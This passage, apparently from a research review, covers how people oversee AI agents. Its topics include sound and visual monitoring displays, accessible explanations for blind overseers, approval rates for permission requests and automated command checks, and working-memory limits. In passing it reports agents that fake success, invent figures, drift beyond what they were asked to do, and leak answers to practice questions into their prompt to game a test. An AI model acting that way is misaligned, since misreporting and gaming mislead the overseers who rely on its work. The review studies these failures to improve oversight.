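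Giving each number its own note would not work either, because people can follow only a few sounds at once. Perry had to limit a spoken menu to three voices, and Simmons and colleagues found that even four robots sounded congested.

CAITLIN's listeners also knew what a loop should do, but nobody knows what a given number in an activation should be. *Deep Sensory Substitution* (2020) suggests one way to make unfamiliar data easier to hear, which is to train a neural network to turn it into sounds resembling human speech, as the paper does with images of faces. A similar network could turn activations into distinct syllables, but listeners would have to learn what the syllables meant. Teaching them would require examples of activations with known meanings, and a designer who had those could instead train a probe on them and give listeners its output directly.

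### A sound made from three decoded signals

A more practical design would decode a few signals first and turn only those into sound. Suppose the researcher with the spreadsheet agent has three probes that read the agent's activations at every token, and each probe estimates the probability of one problem. The researcher hears a soft note every five seconds.

| Decoded signal | Sound when all is well | Sound when something may be wrong |
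|---|---|---|
| The model is guessing | A low note | The note rises with the probability |
| Its answer conflicts with a tool's result | A steady note | The note wavers above 50% |
| It is departing from its instructions | No extra sound | A knock above 90% |

If the pitch covers one octave, from 220 to 440 Hz, the frequency for a probability p is:

f = 220 × 2^p

Now a website fails to load, and the agent starts filling in figures from memory. The probability of guessing rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so the note rises six semitones, from 236 to 333 Hz. The researcher can hear that the agent may be guessing, but has to check the spreadsheet and trace to find out which figures are affected.

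The designer also has to decide how to combine many tokens into one note. If the agent writes 20 tokens a second, each note covers 100 of them. Suppose the probability is 0.9 at one token, where the agent invents a figure, and 0.05 at the other 99. The average is 0.0585, which raises the note by a tenth of a semitone, a change the researcher would almost certainly miss.

Using the highest probability instead of the average would raise the note by more than ten semitones. But it would also make false alarms common. If the probe wrongly gives 0.9 or more on one token in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 tokens is:

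1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

In an hour of 720 notes, the researcher would hear roughly 69 false warnings. Requiring several neighbouring tokens to agree would remove many of them but would also hide a problem that appeared at only one token.

Before using the sounds, the designer could check whether people can interpret them. In an online study, Simmons and colleagues showed people a circle moving across a screen while a sound tracked a hidden value that rose and fell, and asked them to identify the point at which the value peaked. The same task would work for the guessing signal. The designer should also compare the sounds with three visual gauges, since any benefit might come from the probes rather than the sounds.

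### Explanations for people who cannot see the display

Speech may be the only practical way for a blind overseer to get an explanation of what an AI system is doing, but researchers have rarely asked blind people whether such explanations work. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. The most common methods were SHAP, in 33 studies, and LIME, in 30. Both estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer, and researchers usually show the results as charts. Only three studies discussed accessibility, mostly in relation to colour blindness, and only one included people who reported a visual impairment.

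Peixoto and colleagues then designed explanations for an imagined traffic manager with sight loss, who reviews an AI system's suggestions for traffic lights, routes and speed limits and decides whether to use them. They consulted experts and held a design session with people who have sight loss. Simple explanations seemed easier to understand than detailed ones, and people needed more than one way to receive them. These findings are preliminary, and a simpler explanation may leave out the detail that would reveal a bad suggestion.

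*The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) explains why a spoken description is not always enough. An app that identifies objects for a blind person might justify its answer with a heatmap over the photograph, but the user can see neither. The user could hear a spoken explanation but still could not check it against the photograph. Choudhury proposes separating claims that people can check with another sense, such as an object's texture, from those they cannot, such as its colour. The paper is a literature survey and an argument, with no user test. Its search of four accessibility and computing venues found 147 papers, of which only five were relevant, and Choudhury added five from elsewhere.

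Blind people have already developed ways to check AI systems. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six blind or low-vision people about the tools they use and two imagined situations, but did not test an interface. One participant scanned a tin's barcode and compared the result with the AI's description. Another photographed an object three or four times and trusted an answer that kept recurring. The barcode is the better check because it is independent of the AI, which might make the same mistake in every photograph.

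Participants preferred conversation to a fixed description, and one wanted a short answer first with the option to hear more. Another liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and hear that it was actually maroon. Being able to challenge an answer is useful, but the revised answer may also be wrong. Participants also tended to blame their own photography for the AI's errors. Sakib and colleagues warn that this would be more dangerous with agents, because users who blame themselves for an error in step two may let the agent continue.

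Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska (2026), in *From Plots to Words*, propose writing explanations from a model's own signals instead of describing its charts. Their system forecasts the load on a computer cluster. A description of the chart might read, "The load will reach 90% by noon." With the model's signals, the system could add that the forecast depends mainly on the past hour and could be wrong by 20 percentage points. A screen reader can speak that sentence, which includes information the line on the chart may not show. Emacspeak similarly spoke a program's data rather than its screen.

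Keleşoğlu and colleagues compared text based on the forecast numbers alone with text that also drew on charts and model signals. A language model acting as judge rated the fuller version up to 32% better. No users took part, and the gain is hard to interpret. The scoring criteria included awareness of the model, which favours text written from model signals. In addition, GPT-5 mini wrote the basic version, while the system used the stronger GPT-5.2 when it added charts, so the stronger model may account for some of the improvement.

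## Supervising AI agents while they work

People who supervise AI agents rarely see the model's internals, so they rely on the agent's messages, actions and results. They need different information from these while the agent is running in the background, when they have just come back to it, and when it has finished. Researchers have tested displays for all three situations with people and AI agents, so most of the evidence in this section comes from studies of AI oversight. Most of the displays were visual, and most of the experiments were small.

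| Moment | What the overseer has to decide | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs in the background | Whether to stop other work and look | Whether the agent is working, waiting for an answer, stuck or finished |
| The overseer returns | Whether to let the agent continue, redirect it or stop it | What has changed since the last look, what the agent is doing now, and any question it needs answered |
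| The overseer checks the result | Whether to accept it | What the task required, what the agent assumed, which sources it used and what it failed to find |

A display that gives people enough information at one moment may not do so at the next. Some people in Chang and colleagues' survey relied on a notification to learn that an AI tool had finished, but then had to scroll through logs or old messages to work out what it had done.

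### A coloured window beside the work

Chang and colleagues designed Sidekick for people who do other work while an agent operates a computer. A small window stays on top of the person's other windows and shows a one-sentence summary of the agent's progress, a screenshot and a colour. An AI model compares the screen before and after each action to judge whether the action worked. The window is green while things go well. It turns yellow after more than three failures in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick also pauses the agent.

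When the person returns, a voice summarises what the agent has done, and screenshots of the steps play in time with the speech. The agent waits until the summary ends. If the person stays to watch, the voice reads out the agent's reasoning, with sound effects for clicks and typing.

Thirty people, aged about 23 on average, solved two-digit sums while an agent copied students' marks into a spreadsheet. Chang and colleagues had instructed the agent to put two random errors into each column of 16 marks. Participants earned one point for each correct sum and three for each correct mark, but lost 12 for each wrong mark, which gave them a reason to check. Everyone did eight sessions of eight minutes, two without an agent and two with each of three displays. The first display was an ordinary chat window behind the sums, the second added a small window with text summaries, and the third was Sidekick.

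| Average per session | Chat only | Chat and peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Visits to the agent's window | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds per visit | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People left significantly fewer errors with Sidekick than with either of the other displays. Their total score was significantly higher than with peripheral text, but not than with chat alone (p = 0.079). The number and length of their visits to the agent did not differ significantly, so they seem to have caught more errors without checking more.

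Most of Sidekick's lead over chat on the spreadsheet came from these corrections. A wrong mark scores 15 points less than a right one, so 1.2 fewer errors account for 18 of the 19.5 points between the two scores.

The arithmetic scores did not differ significantly either, and Chang and colleagues conclude that Sidekick did not disrupt the main task. But subtracting the spreadsheet score from the total leaves about 64 points for arithmetic with Sidekick, compared with 69 for chat and 70 for peripheral text. This difference could be chance, or doing better on the spreadsheet could have lowered people's arithmetic scores by about 8%. One participant preferred plain chat because Sidekick had "too many things going on". A real drop in arithmetic scores would also help explain why Sidekick's lead in total score was uncertain.

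### Why a steady colour was misleading

Peripheral text did worse than expected. People scored 139 with it and 115 with no agent, a difference that was not statistically reliable. One participant found it impossible to calculate and read the summaries at the same time. Multiple resource theory would predict this, since both tasks need the eyes and working memory.

The text window's colour also never changed, which one participant said made it seem that everything was fine. In Sidekick, a steady green means that a program has checked the agent's recent actions and found few failures. No program was checking the actions shown in the text window, so its steady colour conveyed no information, though it looked like a status light. The 3D printer's sounds used silence to represent a normal temperature, which was ambiguous in the same way.

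False reassurance may have lowered the scores of people using peripheral text. Calculated from the points, the number of correct marks at the end of a session was roughly 36 out of 48 with chat, 32 with peripheral text and 38 with Sidekick. People with peripheral text left slightly fewer errors than people with chat, so they must have lost points mainly on cells that stayed empty. They may have left a stalled agent alone because its window looked normal, although Chang and colleagues did not test this. A designer could avoid the problem by making the window grey when nothing is checking the agent, or by showing when it was last checked.

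A green window in Sidekick can also mislead. It turns yellow only after more than three failures in a row, so it could easily stay green when an agent enters one wrong mark in an otherwise correct column. The colours are probably better at revealing a stuck agent than a single typing error, such as 56 instead of 65.

### What sound contributed to Sidekick

The experiment cannot show whether sound helped. Compared with chat, Sidekick added colours, thumbnails, summaries, speech, sound effects, a replay and an automatic pause, all at once. The pause alone could have improved the results, because it stops a stuck agent from doing more damage even if the person notices nothing. The replay also gave people information that the chat window did not show.

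Participants mostly credited the visual parts. Twenty-one of the 30 said the colours helped them see the agent's state and step in, 19 mentioned the summaries, and 12 mentioned the thumbnails. One participant valued the voice because it continued after they switched back to the sums and confirmed that the agent was still working properly. Others thought speech was unnecessary when they could watch the agent. Some found the colour changes distracting and suggested brief sounds instead.

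Researchers could isolate the effect of sound by giving everyone the same window and the same pause, and adding a chime for half of them when the window turned red. The chime might make little difference in this experiment, because the window sat beside the sums on the same screen. It would be more useful to someone reading a printed page or away from the desk.

### Permission requests

Agents also bring their overseers' attention back by asking for permission, for example to run a command or delete a file. The overseer then has to decide quickly about one step, often without having followed the earlier ones.

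According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command.

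In a more direct test, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful with their own files for manual approval to look safe.

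The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, and 110 got past both. Together, the two would have blocked 89.6%, so human review would have added almost nothing. The comparison does not include harmless commands that the automated check would block, and each false block can interrupt the agent or its overseer.

Many people overstate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. Practitioners also judged the same permission differently depending on the task and how much of the system the action would affect, so a request that gives only the type of action leaves out information they need.

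*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces part of the problem to uninformative requests. It analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

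Changing the modality would not fix an uninformative request, because a spoken command is no easier to judge than a written one and disappears sooner. A request that described the command's effect, such as "This will delete 14 files outside the project folder", would be better in either form.

Sound alerts could still become more practical if fewer requests reached the overseer. Suppose an overseer runs four agents and each asks for permission 15 times an hour. A chime for every request would sound once a minute, and the overseer would soon mute it. If an automated check settled 95% of the requests, the chime would sound three times an hour, and each one would be more likely to matter. But the overseer would have to trust the check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposed systems and five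 commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they could not inspect.

### The demand for sound

People who run several agents at once want to know when to check on them. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four coding sessions open and looks at them when necessary. Before the automated check existed, the engineer built a prototype that sent sensitive requests to Slack, a workplace messaging service, for a person to review. Sighted programmers who tried LipCoder wanted progress sounds so they could leave their desks during long jobs, and some of Sidekick's users asked for short sounds. This is evidence that people want alerts, but not that sound would help them catch more errors.

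Blind programmers have more experience than most people at following an agent by ear. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 screen-reader users (13 blind and three with low vision) who used GitHub Copilot for a set task and then for two weeks of their own work.

Copilot plays a continuous sound while it prepares a response. One programmer said this let him do other things until he heard that the response was ready, whereas with Cursor, a rival tool, he kept checking. This is a good use of sound for peripheral monitoring because the listener needs to know only whether the response is ready, and can find out without switching windows.

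The sounds worked less well in Copilot's agent mode, where it edits files and runs commands in several steps. Copilot kept announcing "Working" and "Progress". It also announced when it needed permission to run a command, but then went back to "Progress", so listeners could not tell that it was waiting for them. One asked whether he was supposed to run the command now and what it was. Another said that if she missed a short announcement, she had no idea what had happened. The interviewers ended up telling participants what Copilot was doing, and one participant described an interviewer as their accessibility feature.

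A better design would use a different sound for waiting and continue or repeat it until the programmer answered. Chen and colleagues also recommend a keyboard shortcut that speaks the agent's current state on demand, which would let people recover a missed announcement without hearing every new one.

Progress sounds can also interrupt work. One programmer was listening to the part of a response that had already arrived when "Progress" interrupted the screen reader, so he had to replay the sentence. Another was working in a different program and wanted to hear from Copilot only when he had to act. A sighted programmer can ignore a progress bar while reading, but a screen-reader user has to listen to both the response and the agent's announcements, so one can interfere with the other.

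Returning to the agent was hard too. People spent nearly 12 of their 44 minutes of programming reviewing its output, longer than on any other activity. In agent mode, a long series of edits and fixes appeared as one block of text, and people struggled to find the latest changes. In one case the agent reported success while a separate window showed an error, and the programmer didn't know about the error until the interviewer pointed it out. A sighted programmer might have noticed it in passing.

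The code editor also used earcons to mark changes in the code. Some people mixed them up or forgot what they meant. One programmer could not tell them apart at first but came to prefer them to spoken labels, which would have interrupted the code. Another wanted to hear how many changes there were and which one he had reached. This would be easy to add as speech and would guard against approving a set of changes after hearing only some of them.

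Too much output can be a problem even without progress sounds. In *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers*, Flores-Saviaga, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025) observed ten developers with visual impairments using Copilot. The developers found it useful, but it overwhelmed them with suggestions, and they wanted "AI timeouts". They also had trouble switching between their own code and the assistant's. Neither study compared the same agent with and without sound, so they are useful mainly for showing which sounds confuse people and why.

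### Checking a finished result

When an agent finishes, the overseer has to decide whether to accept the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this decision, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. The most common fault in the aquarium task, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several doubted what the agent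 was doing but did not check.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. The researchers prepared the displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation display explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, marked the ones the agent had completed, and set out its assumptions, for example, that the family would bring no guests. The full trace was always available.

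| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on all answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took the longest. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. Some people found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

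For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the specification to the trace, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement that the agent had met, a yellow question mark one whose status was unknown, and a red cross one that the evidence contradicted. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

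| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The difference in accuracy is 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The gain in speed applies only to errors that people found. Across all answers, they saved just 12 seconds. The intervals for both speed and accuracy are consistent with no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes that possibility. The results are too uncertain to show that the interface is worse than the ordinary trace, but they give little reason to think that it makes oversight more reliable.

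People could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life. If so, both the displays and false confidence would matter more outside the laboratory.

### How a reasonable process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Trusting an answer for this reason was the most prominent form of overreliance in the second study. In that study, people who used the flowchart, which emphasized process the most, were also the least accurate at judging wrong answers.

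The aquarium task shows why this happens. A sensible plan would be to find the daily prices and the price of a pass, multiply the daily prices by four visits and subtract. The plan is the same whether the agent reads the child's price from the official website or makes it up, so someone who checks only the plan won't catch a made-up price.

A reasonable process is still some evidence, but it may be very weak. Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is:

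(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 73%

The overseer's confidence should rise by only three percentage points. Looking up the child's price on the aquarium's website would be a much stronger test, because a wrong answer would probably fail it.

Evidence can mislead in the same way as a plan. Some people trusted a wrong answer because it came with supporting screenshots, without looking at every one. Others checked the arithmetic, where they could be sure of the answer, and missed an error elsewhere. The final interface gave a requirement a green tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even when the claim was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. A tick that an independent program has verified should look different from one that only repeats the agent's claim.

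The participants wanted to know which information the agent had failed to find, which sources it had not tried and where it could have chosen differently. A record of the agent's actions leaves these things out, but a better display might include them. The participants also changed their minds about what counted as a good answer. One was satisfied with five of the six tuna recipes, so a program that checks requirements cannot always decide for the overseer whether an answer is good enough.

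### Finding facts in a long trace

Better organisation can make a trace quicker to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for people who run many long tasks at once. It draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. The user can open a desk to see the agent's actions, a timeline, its files and its commands, and can send it new instructions.

Eight people answered questions about two finished runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard viewer for the same kind of agent. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the standard viewer. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer, though one low score of 50% with the standard viewer accounts for part of the gap. Both displays contained the same categories of information, so the benefit probably came from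 how AgentGUI arranged it.

This result is more positive than that of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but the task was easier. Zhao and colleagues asked specific questions, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and told people where to look. An overseer usually has to work out what to ask. The study could also have tested how many readers noticed a serious fault in one of the runs by asking whether they would accept the result. In that run, the agent had broken its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into its final prompt. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test.

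AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that breaks a task into criteria, checks the agent's files against them and sends the agent back if something is missing. In a test with small models that had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records, one check raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the most capable model. The completion rate measured whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. A program could therefore do this part of the checking, leaving the overseer more time to check the contents.

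### How developers oversee coding agents

Developers do much of their oversight before an agent starts. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so other developers may work differently.

When they did watch a running agent, they relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One of them had noticed that agents began to do things they hadn't been asked to do after 30 minutes to an hour. A background display could easily show such signs. A system could also play a sound when an agent had run for twice as long as expected. This would need no access to the agent's internals, but it would not alert anyone to an agent that went wrong quickly.

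The developers used four shortcuts to review finished work. They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

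Tests are the most useful of these shortcuts because they check the result rather than the agent's description of it. But they catch only faults someone thought to test for, and agents often write the tests themselves. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. Others would not go that far. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues needed someone who knew exactly how it worked, while another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes.

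When an agent corrects one line, it may change others without good reason, so developers felt they had to reread everything after each attempt. They also understood the agent's code less well than their own, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. A display that separated the requested correction from all other changes would let them review the unrequested changes first.

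## Designing for overseers with limited attention or working memory

Rereading everything an agent has changed takes time, memory and concentration, and many overseers are short of at least one of these. Four limits can make this review difficult, and an interface that eases one may not help with another. Most of the evidence comes from studies of students, who often supervised simulated drones. The main exception is a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant.

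### Four limits that look alike

Suppose an agent fills a spreadsheet column with last year's prices and the overseer accepts it. An overseer with a small working-memory capacity may have read the year but forgotten it before reaching the column. One who was busy with other work may never have looked, and one who had been watching for two hours may have looked without taking it in. A newcomer may have seen the year but not known that the prices change every January.

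Dual-task experiments are the best guide to how busy overseers will perform, because participants also have to divide their attention. *The effect of a secondary task on identification accuracy* describes one in which 37 people without clinical training identified oxygen ranges by ear, with and without arithmetic to do. The arithmetic lowered median accuracy from 100% to 95% with an enhanced pulse oximeter tone and from 80% to 73% with a conventional one. Accuracy was higher with the enhanced tone in both conditions, but the drop caused by the arithmetic was not significantly smaller than with the conventional tone.

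Such experiments are a poorer guide to people whose working memory is always small. A student doing sums loses some capacity for a few minutes, whereas someone with a small capacity has had years to form compensating habits, such as writing things down. Studies that measure each person's capacity are more relevant to this group. A ten-minute experiment is little guide to long watches, because nobody's attention has had time to fade.

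Results from students should apply better to new overseers than to experienced ones. Experts can recognise a familiar pattern as one thing instead of several, which may be why anaesthetists coped better than other people with a sonification of a patient's breathing. New overseers may still learn a display quickly. In Schuett's (2019) *Measuring the Effects of Display Design and Individual Differences*, listeners heard several changing values at once. They initially did better with weather sounds designed by an expert than with health sounds that Schuett had assigned arbitrarily, but less than an hour of practice removed the difference. Learning the job itself, such as which prices an agent should have used, could take far longer.

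### Speech, text and working memory

The psychologist Alan Baddeley divided working memory into one part for words, another for images and positions, and a central executive that manages both, as *Effects of cell phone presence on the control of visual attention* explains. Rehearsing a phone number uses the verbal part, and picturing a route uses the visual one. Text enters through the eyes, but people tend to turn printed words into inner speech, so it also ends up in the verbal part.

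In *Reducing Cognitive Load by Mixing Auditory and Visual Presentation Modes*, Mousavi, Low and Sweller (1995) found that students who heard explanations of geometry diagrams solved later problems faster than students who read the explanations. Psychologists call this the modality effect. It gives teachers a reason to talk over a diagram instead of printing the explanation beside it, so that students don't have to look back and forth between the two.

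The modality effect is probably smaller than it first appeared. Ginns (2005) combined 43 results in *Meta-Analysis of the Modality Effect* and found an average benefit of 0.72 of a standard deviation, so the average listener would outperform about 76% of readers. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Reinwein (2012) corrected for this in *Does the Modality Effect Exist?*, the benefit fell to about 0.20, and the average listener would outperform only 58% of readers.

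Long passages can reverse the advantage of speech over text. Leahy and Sweller (2011), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Modality of Presentation and the Transient Information Effect*, taught schoolchildren to read temperature graphs. The children learned more from speech when the explanations were shorter, but more from text when the explanations were long. Listeners can't look back as readers can, so they have to remember whatever they will need later.

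The modality effect will therefore probably help overseers little when an agent reports on its work. The report is often long and may have no diagram, and the overseer could read it at their own pace. Ginns found that speech had much less of an advantage when learners controlled the pace. These results also come from students who were giving a lesson their full attention.

### Hearing and reading a 600-word summary

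Suppose the spreadsheet agent produces a 600-word summary when it finishes. The researcher would need four minutes to hear it at 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, or 2 minutes 24 seconds to read it at 250 words a minute. A practised screen-reader user listening at 300 words a minute would finish in two minutes, so reading is not always faster.

The memory problem is harder to avoid. At word 90, the researcher hears that the agent used 2024 prices because this year's page would not load. Three minutes later, at word 540, they hear that the total is 12% under budget. They have to remember the first fact to realise that the saving may be false. A reader who has forgotten it can find it again in the text in a few seconds.

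The researcher could not write much of their own paper during those four minutes either. A short spoken cue would interrupt them far less: "Spreadsheet finished. Two prices are from 2024. Details are on the screen." These 12 words take about five seconds to say. The researcher learns of the doubtful prices before seeing the total, and can read the full summary on the screen later.

### Remembering sounds without words

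Nees (2016), in *Have We Forgotten Auditory Sensory Memory?*, points out that researchers often test memory for tones and other non-speech sounds by playing two of them three to five seconds apart and asking whether they match. People may be able to do this from a fading trace of the first sound, without using working memory, so someone who passes the test might still be unable to compare a tone with one they heard a minute ago. This is another reason to play a reference note just before each reading, as in the reactor example.

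Following several sounds at once is harder still. Li and Walker (2019), in *Mixed Speech and Non-Speech Auditory Displays*, asked 97 students to follow five vital signs of a virtual patient. The researchers combined the signs into three streams, or groups of sounds that a listener hears as one, and placed them to the left, right and centre. After each clip, the students chose which of five possible trends described the change in one of the signs.

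Students got 8.7 of 20 questions right at first and 10.2 after practice with feedback. Guessing would give about four. The students had nothing else to do, so an overseer with other work would probably do worse. Replacing two or three of the sounds with spoken numbers made no significant difference. Li and Walker also designed a version with five voices but dropped it after a pilot because people struggled to follow even one.

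### Working memory and supervising automation

People with more working-memory capacity tend to work better with automation. In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) combined earlier studies for the US Air Force.

| Ability | Correlation with performance using automation | Correlation with monitoring | Correlation with multitasking |
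|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Self-rated attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning about new problems | No studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The correlation of 0.43 between working memory and performance with automation means that someone one standard deviation below average in working memory would typically perform 0.43 of a standard deviation below average. Squaring the correlations shows that working memory accounts for about 18% of the differences in performance with automation and 10% of those in monitoring, so most of the variation between overseers must have other sources. Spatial ability, for example, was a better predictor of performance with automation, with a correlation of 0.52.

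Working memory seems to matter most when the automation is wrong. In an experiment summarised in CATLAB's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), Rovira and colleagues varied how much of a task the automation did and whether it was right. More automation improved people's performance when it was right and worsened it when it was wrong, and the harm was greater for people with lower working memory. They also trusted the automation more. This is dangerous in an overseer, because the people whose performance suffers most from a wrong recommendation may be the least inclined to question it. Not every experiment has found such a link, and results for older people are mixed.

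Experiments in which people supervised several drones suggest that messages can add to the supervisor's burden. *Statistical modelling of networked human-automation performance using working memory capacity* (Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues, 2014) reports that the effects of a heavier task and of poorer messages depended on the supervisor's working memory. *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles* (McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues, 2014) studied pairs of people who defended an airspace and communicated by text chat. Pairs that wrote more words did worse, but those that shared the enemy's location more often did better. Struggling pairs may have had more to discuss, so this does not prove that writing more caused the poor results.

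Adding drones also makes them harder to manage. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, performance fell sharply when people went from three drones to five, and again from five to seven. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* managed three comfortably but found more than six harder, partly because the drones' activities affected one another. Going from three drones to six raises the number of possible pairs from three to 15. Grouping the drones into teams let people manage each team's behaviour instead of every drone's. Grouping might also help with AI agents that depend on one another's results, but agents on unrelated tasks have no such interactions to track.

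### Is memory really the problem?

Psychologists disagree about what working-memory tests measure. Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, argue that much of the tests' power to predict performance comes from attention control, the ability to keep a goal in mind, resist distraction and drop information that no longer matters. The tests make people remember items while doing something else, so they measure both memory and attention control. Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022), in *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, make a similar argument, though Engle co-wrote both reviews.

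The Air Force figures seem to contradict this, since attention control was the weaker predictor in all three columns. But people in those studies rated their own attention, which they may not judge well. Lee and Engle cite studies that tested attention control directly, and in those it accounted for most of the differences in multitasking.

If overseers cannot hold enough in memory, a written record solves much of the problem. If they have trouble controlling their attention, the record helps only when they look at it, and removing distractions matters more. In one set of experiments in Lee and Engle's review, when people were supposed to ignore a voice, those with low working memory capacity were more often distracted by hearing their own name in it. When people were supposed to follow two things at once, those with high capacity were more likely to notice their name. Overseers with low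 capacity may therefore be more distracted by irrelevant background speech and more likely to miss important spoken alerts.

Keeping a record on the screen is still a sensible precaution, because it takes little effort and overseers get interrupted. Drews and Musters (2015), in *Individual differences in interrupted task performance*, found that interruptions to a navigation task hurt performance more in people with low working-memory capacity. People also choose how much to remember. In a copying task described in *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, those who scored higher on tests of working memory and attention control tended to hold more details in mind. A lasting display lets the others look again.

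Where possible, the record should also compare values for the overseer. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes drone operators who had to remember to check the aircraft's health during a mission and compare the readings by hand with the manufacturer's checklist. A redesigned form marked faults in orange or red, so the operators no longer needed to remember the limits. An agent's display could similarly show the requested year beside the year of each price and mark any mismatch.

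### Older overseers and overseers with ADHD

Age alone is a poor basis for choosing a modality. In *The effects of multimodal feedback on older adults' task performance*, Jacko, Emery and colleagues (2004) had older people drag items on a computer screen with feedback by sight, sound, touch or a combination. Experienced computer users responded well to every combination, while people without experience responded well to sound with touch but poorly to touch with sight. Dragging an item is much simpler than overseeing an agent, but the result suggests that designers should ask what an older overseer is used to before simplifying the interface.

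Lee and Engle cite a meta-analysis in which people with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did worse on working-memory tests. They attribute part of the difference to trouble selecting what to attend to, and note that motivation and alertness also matter. It is therefore reasonable to try hiding agents that have finished their work and letting the overseer silence unimportant sounds. The evidence comes from psychological tests and brain recordings, so a designer would need to check these ideas with overseers who have ADHD.

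### Attention over a two-hour watch

In a longer experiment, Wohleber et al. (2019) had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with a task roughly every 30 seconds. In one task, the students counted green diamonds among other symbols. In another, they checked whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. The automation recommended an answer each time, and the student confirmed or changed it. Its recommendations were right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

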